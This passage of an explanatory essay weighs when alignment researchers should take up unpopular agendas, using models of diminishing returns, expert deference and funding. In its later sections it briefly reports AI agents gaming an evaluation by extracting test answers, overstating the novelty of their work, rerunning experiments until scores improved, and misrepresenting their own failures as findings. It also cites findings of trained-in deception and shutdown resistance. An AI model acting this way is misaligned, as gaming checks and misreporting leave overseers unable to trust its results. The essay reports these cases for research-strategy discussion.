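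Others would rather spend the effort on foundations. In most sciences, experiments eventually decide between rival theories, but two alignment agendas may make the same predictions about every existing system and differ only about one that nobody has built. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compares work within an agenda to rowing and evaluation of the agenda itself to steering, and calls for more steering. Under this approach, researchers would state their assumptions openly, critics would look for the weakest ones, and the field would aim to agree on claims of the form "if this agenda succeeds, it will have helped to align advanced AI."

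This is good advice, and it doesn't require the field to agree on which agenda is best. The essay even recommends inventing new ones. Agreement of this limited kind would help contrarians too, since a funder who thinks an agenda has a 5% chance of success needs to know what success would be worth.

### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

A researcher deciding what to think of an agenda can study it herself or trust people who know more. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum and its sister site LessWrong have argued for years about how to balance the two. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes the case for trust. Lewis argues that on most questions people should pay hardly any attention to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should adopt an idealized consensus of experts. This goes further than Christensen's advice to the two diners, because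 someone comparing her view with those of a hundred experts is only one person among many, and usually not the best informed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He thinks outsiders can sometimes see that a field's incentives stop its experts from finding the right answer. In one example, a standard light box had failed to relieve his partner's winter depression. He could find no research on using far more light, so he filled their home with bright bulbs, and it seemed to help. AE Studio's suspicion about prestige is an argument of this type. But people who think they have found such a failure are often wrong, and Yudkowsky's successes don't show how often.

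Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave more practical advice in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022). Newcomers often feel they must work out the whole case for AI risk before doing anything. Nanda thinks this pressure is harmful, and that deferring to well-chosen experts will often give more accurate answers. He still recommends developing an *inside view*, an understanding of the problem based on one's own reasoning, mainly because it leads to better research. A researcher makes many small decisions about what to try next, and she can't consult an expert about each one. A researcher who follows this advice could rely on others to judge how likely an agenda is to succeed while forming her own detailed view of how to pursue it.

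Many forum writers also report two opinions. An *impression* is what someone would think if she set aside other people's beliefs, and is much like Barnett's inclination. Her *all-things-considered belief* takes those beliefs into account. Lewis drew the same distinction, between a credence "by my lights" and a credence "all things considered."

Suppose a researcher who has studied natural abstractions gives the agenda a 30% chance of helping, and five equally good judges each give it 5%. If she weighs all six opinions equally, her all-things-considered belief is about 9%. A funder then asks all six for their views and averages the answers. If everyone reports their own impression, before adjusting for the others' opinions, the funder also arrives at about 9%. If she reports 9% and the others report 5%, the funder gets less than 6%, because her answer already includes the other five opinions.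 Counting those opinions again removes most of her dissent from the average, even though nobody has learned anything new about natural abstractions.

Reporting both numbers prevents this mistake, as it did for the drug researchers. But people who learned the subject from the same few essays will still tend to make the same errors.

Deference also requires knowing what other people think. AE Studio asked its respondents for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' views. They accurately predicted which research directions the community favored, but wrongly predicted that it expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, within five years. A newcomer in 2024 who deferred to the supposed consensus on that question would have adopted a view that most alignment researchers didn't hold.

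### What the two sides dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that researchers must believe in an agenda to work on it. Shimi wanted more work on proposals he wouldn't have bet on, and AE Studio calls its ten ideas first-pass guesses. Lewis's argument is about what to believe, so a researcher who accepts it can give an agenda a 9% chance and still spend years on it. Premise 2 of the argument for standing firm, that rival approaches need firm believers, therefore plays little part in the debate.

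Contrarians and their critics disagree mainly about where another researcher would contribute most. Contrarians think the popular agendas could fail together because they share assumptions, and that the next person would add more elsewhere. Their critics think most neglected ideas are neglected for good reason, and that popular agendas still have plenty of valuable work left. Both could be right about different agendas. The answer also depends on who would do the work. The field loses little if mathematicians who would otherwise stay in pure mathematics try something strange, but it may lose a lot if an experienced engineer leaves a safety team at an AI company to do so.

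Some of this could be checked using Arb Research's review, which has been published every year since 2023. The 2025 edition includes a list of inactive agendas called the graveyard. Someone could record which of all the agendas in the 2023 edition, popular or not, produced results that other researchers later used. Unlike Manifund's list of successes, this record would include forgotten agendas. But it would only measure usefulness for the AI systems of the past three years, and many contrarians are working on problems they expect only in later systems.

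## When an alignment researcher should take up a contrarian agenda

Suppose the field gives alignment agenda A a 70% chance of being workable and agenda B a 1% chance. Twenty researchers work on A and none on B. A newcomer wants to join whichever agenda she would help more. In Kitcher's formula, each new person closes a fixed share of the gap between an agenda's current chance of success and its ceiling, here 70% for A and 1% for B. Her choice depends on how large that share is.

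| Share of the gap each person closes | What she adds on A | What she adds on B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.00017 | 0.003 | B, by a factor of 18 |
| 19% | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | About even |
| 10% | 0.0085 | 0.001 | A, by a factor of 8.5 |
| 3% | 0.0114 | 0.0003 | A, by a factor of 38 |

If each person closes 30% of the gap, the first twenty bring A to within 0.06 percentage points of its ceiling, and she can add almost nothing there. If each person closes 3%, they bring A to only 32%. The field's opinion of B is the same in every row, so the two sides can't settle where she should work by arguing only about B's chances.

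Her own opinion of B may matter less than she thinks. Suppose she gives B a 10% chance after studying it herself, but 1% after hearing from her colleagues. If each person closes 30% of the gap, B is the better choice at either figure. If each person closes 3%, A is almost four times better even at 10%. Conciliating changes her choice only if each person closes between about 9% and 19% of the gap.

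Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that they have far more exciting directions than researchers, which would put alignment near the bottom of the table. Their experiment also suggests this. The problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two people spent seven days on four promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. AI agents then raised this to 97% in 800 combined hours. The two experts had evidently left a lot undone after a week, but that is little evidence of what a twenty-first colleague would add after years.

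The choice between A and B also depends on how many people already work on A. Even if each person closes only 3% of the gap, B becomes the better choice once that number reaches about 140.

### Deadlines and personal fit

A shorter deadline can reverse the answer. Suppose each researcher would have closed 30% of the gap in the time they expected to have, and then that time is cut in half. Each now closes about 16%, so the twenty people on A leave much more for a newcomer to do. The newcomer would add 0.0032 on A and 0.0016 on B, which makes A twice as good even though nobody has changed their mind about either agenda. If B also needs a year or two of preparation before it produces anything, it falls further behind.

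Personal fit can settle a close case like this one. A mathematician who would get twice as much done on B as on A would be equally useful on either. In the bottom row of the table, she would have to be 38 times as productive on B for the two to be equally useful, and hardly anyone's talents differ that much between agendas. Fit can also count against dissent. Wu and O'Connor warn that steering scientists away from the projects they prefer may make them less productive and less focused.

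The example also assumes that one person can make progress on B alone. If B needs a team of five before it produces anything, a lone newcomer adds almost nothing, and she should first find out whether four others would join her.

### How far the models fit alignment

A lone tester is valuable in a bandit model because otherwise nobody would learn about the option. Wu and O'Connor point out that these models treat the options as independent, although in science researchers often learn something about one theory by testing another. Alignment agendas overlap a great deal because most of them study the same language models. For example, according to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that models won't easily manage to deceive people without practice and that they learn roughly human concepts. People who work on control or interpretability can test both assumptions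 without joining that agenda.

Some findings still depend on someone trying an odd experiment. Researchers found that training models on one narrow antisocial task could make the models deceptive or resistant to shutdown in general, though nobody had trained or rewarded that behavior. Arb Research says this new agenda quickly led to much exciting work. Theories of agency probably fit the bandit model best, since people who run experiments on current models are unlikely to prove the theorists' conjectures by accident. A researcher considering a contrarian agenda should therefore ask whether ordinary work will answer her question within a few years anyway, because if so she can wait.

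The models are a poorer fit for how alignment researchers interpret results. Each trial in Zollman's simulations succeeds or fails at what the researchers care about, but alignment researchers usually have only a substitute measure. The weak-to-strong problem had an unusually clear score, and even that proved misleading. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production and that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. One agent extracted the test answers by trying different responses and watching how the server reacted. Anthropic says that most alignment problems are much less clearly defined than this one.

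Poor results can mislead as well. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the published paper in training. It tried to implement the technique and gave up after several experiments with negative results. The technique does work, so the failures came from the way the model carried it out. Someone working on B can also get negative results from poor execution, and doesn't know whether B works at all.

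Researchers may have enough time for transient diversity, in which they pursue different approaches before converging, at least on agendas that use current models. Views in the field on control and sparse coding changed within a few years. A mathematical theory of agency could take much longer, so researchers on such agendas may face the problem of fast science, where a decision has to be made before the evidence is in.

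Kitcher's formula also leaves out any harm a failed agenda does beyond wasting effort. A company may release a system it should have held back because a flawed method seemed to work. In the top row of the table, the newcomer adds 0.3 percentage points to the field's chance of success by working on B. If a false assurance would do as much harm as a success would do good, a 0.3% chance that her work produces one would cancel her whole contribution.

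The size of this risk depends on who relies on the work. A developer is unlikely to release a model because of an unfinished theorem about agents, but might release one because a new monitor found no sign of deception. Popular agendas probably carry more of this risk, since developers already use their methods. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that its evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment and that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A contrarian whose work companies could use should say just as plainly where it hasn't been tested.

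### Whether AI makes research more uniform

AI could change all these calculations by doing much of the research itself. The largest study of how AI affects the variety of research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, including about 311,000 identified as using AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how far a sample of papers spreads out in a mathematical space that places similar papers close together. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less.

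Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful. A similar pull in alignment would favor problems with good benchmarks, and AE Studio already suspects that researchers converge too much on those. However, 4.63% is a small difference, most of the AI in the study predates large language models, and the comparison can't show what the same scientists would have studied without AI.

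*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave 12 leading language models papers in materials science and biology and asked for hypotheses that would extend the work. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones by a standard measure of variety, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models. A field therefore gains little variety by putting the same question to several companies' models.

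Such measures may exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) rechecked an influential claim that language models are converging on the same answers. Two answers to the same prompt tend to share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two or three times as often, so some real similarity remained, but nobody has compared it with the similarity among people's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

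The uniformity of AI-generated research ideas seems to depend partly on how people use the models. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a system that generated one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, which left 22 distinct ideas after near-duplicates were merged. The Decoder reports that giving each agent a different starting direction was critical to success on the weak-to-strong problem.

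Models are weaker at coming up with new directions. Owen and Bye gave 3,000 hours of computing time each to two models that had not seen the published technique. The better one achieved 15% of the technique's gains, apparently by copying older methods, and both models overstated the novelty of their work in their write-ups. Similarly, in political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

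Cheap AI labor seems most useful to a contrarian who already has an unusual idea and needs help testing it. The agents on the weak-to-strong problem cost about $22 an hour. At that rate, the $143,000 that Manifund's grantmakers gave to start Timaeus would buy more than 6,000 hours of work. The contrarian would still have to check that work carefully. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own employees. Hall and Myers note that AI is now solving long-open mathematical problems at a remarkable pace, so an agenda that rests on precise conjectures may be much cheaper to test than it was a year ago. AI labor would help much less with an agenda that has neither a precise conjecture nor a score to measure progress.

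AI labor could also make unpopular agendas more attractive to human researchers. If companies assign thousands of agents to A, the agents may soon do the work of 140 people there, and a human newcomer would then add more on B even in the bottom row of the table. This holds only if the agents can do most of the work that A still needs. If A's remaining problems require human judgment, more agents won't reduce what a newcomer can add there.

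Left alone, though, agents may explore too little. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one long run in which an agent avoided risky ideas after failures. The proposed remedy is to require the agent, at regular intervals, to base a hypothesis on a mechanism it hasn't tried, however unlikely it thinks the mechanism is to work. This resembles the epsilon-greedy norm, which made conciliation harmless in Justin and colleagues' simulations. The remedy is only a hypothesis based on a single run, but it would be easy to try. An agent can follow such a rule without believing the idea will work, and it has no career to put at risk.

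### Who bears the cost

Human researchers do have careers to lose. If everyone on a successful agenda has an equal chance of a prize, as in Kitcher's second community, the newcomer in the top row of the table would have a 3.3% chance of the prize on A and 0.3% on B. A is therefore 11 times better for her, even though B is 18 times better for the field. Some of Kitcher's chemists chose the less popular method for the credit because its prospects were respectable, but credit won't draw anyone to a long shot like B.

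If scientists who use AI publish three times as much, as Hao and colleagues' figures suggest, someone whose agenda has few uses for AI may also look unproductive next to her colleagues, even if she works just as well.

If funders compensate people for such risks, as Wu and O'Connor suggest, they can't judge the researchers, or the staff who chose them, mainly by successes. A funder that backed 100 independent projects, each with the newcomer's 0.3% chance of success, would have a 74% chance of seeing all of them fail. Funders could instead ask whether each project gave a clear answer, and reward a well-documented failure with another grant.

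The funder could also pay for several months after a project ends, so that the researcher can find a place on another agenda. This should cost less in alignment than in many sciences. Wu and O'Connor contrast fields such as computational modeling, where people can change topics easily, with brain imaging, where a change may require expensive equipment or long retraining. Most alignment research is closer to computational modeling. A researcher could spend a year on B and return to A with most of her skills intact, provided that employers don't hold the year against her.

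Before funding dissenting research, a funder needs to know whether its field lacks variety. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that each idea can look new on its own while the overall range of ideas narrows. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time won't notice this. A funder could check by grouping each year's proposals by their main assumptions and counting the groups. If the number of groups is falling while applications rise, the funder has a reason to favor proposals outside the main groups.

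### Deciding in advance when to stop

A researcher can almost always blame a failure on her agenda being slow, and sometimes she will be right. To avoid fooling herself, she can decide before she starts which result would end the project, and by what date. A good milestone is one that a workable agenda would probably reach in time and an unworkable one probably wouldn't.

Suppose B has an 80% chance of reaching a certain milestone within two years if it is workable and a 20% chance if it isn't. Reaching the milestone should raise her credence from 1% to about 4%, and missing it should lower her credence to about 0.25%. If she instead chose a milestone that a workable B would reach in two years only 30% of the time, missing it would lower her credence only to about 0.9%, and she would have learned almost nothing about whether to continue. For a slow agenda, she needs either a later date or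 a smaller first result, such as a proof of a special case.

Whether she should stop at 0.25% depends on what else she could do. In the top row of the table, B would be a better use of her time than A even with a 0.25% chance. But another neglected agenda with a 1% chance would be four times as good as B, and there is probably more than one such agenda. Contrarians can easily overlook this because they tend to compare their agenda with the popular one they left.

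She should also decide in advance how many attempts she will make. Both models in Owen and Bye's first test reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one described this as fishing. A researcher whose next grant depends on a good result could do the same. Some failures do deserve another attempt because the experiment was faulty. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which the model GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who doubts the agenda, ideally chosen before the results come in, can check for such faults.

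She may have reason to leave B even if it is doing well. If twenty people join, it is no longer neglected, and she may be more useful elsewhere. A shorter deadline could have the same effect, as the halved-time example showed. She could review the number of people working on B and the time left once a year, and otherwise ignore the weekly ups and downs that would tempt her to quit too early.

Finally, she should tell people how likely she thinks B is to work. The simulations by Hallgren and colleagues suggest that telling them only what B predicts may not be enough. She can report B's predictions, her current credence in B, and the credence she had before hearing from her colleagues. She might write that if B is right, models trained in a certain way will fail a certain test, that her own study of B suggests a 10% chance that it is right, and that she puts the chance at 1% after taking other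 people's views into account.

This candor may mean her objections get less attention, since Nemeth's experiments suggest that people think harder about objections from someone who seems to believe them. But it lets a funder weigh B without counting anyone's opinion twice. It also makes stopping easier, because someone who has said all along that her agenda has a 1% chance of success can report that it failed without retracting anything.
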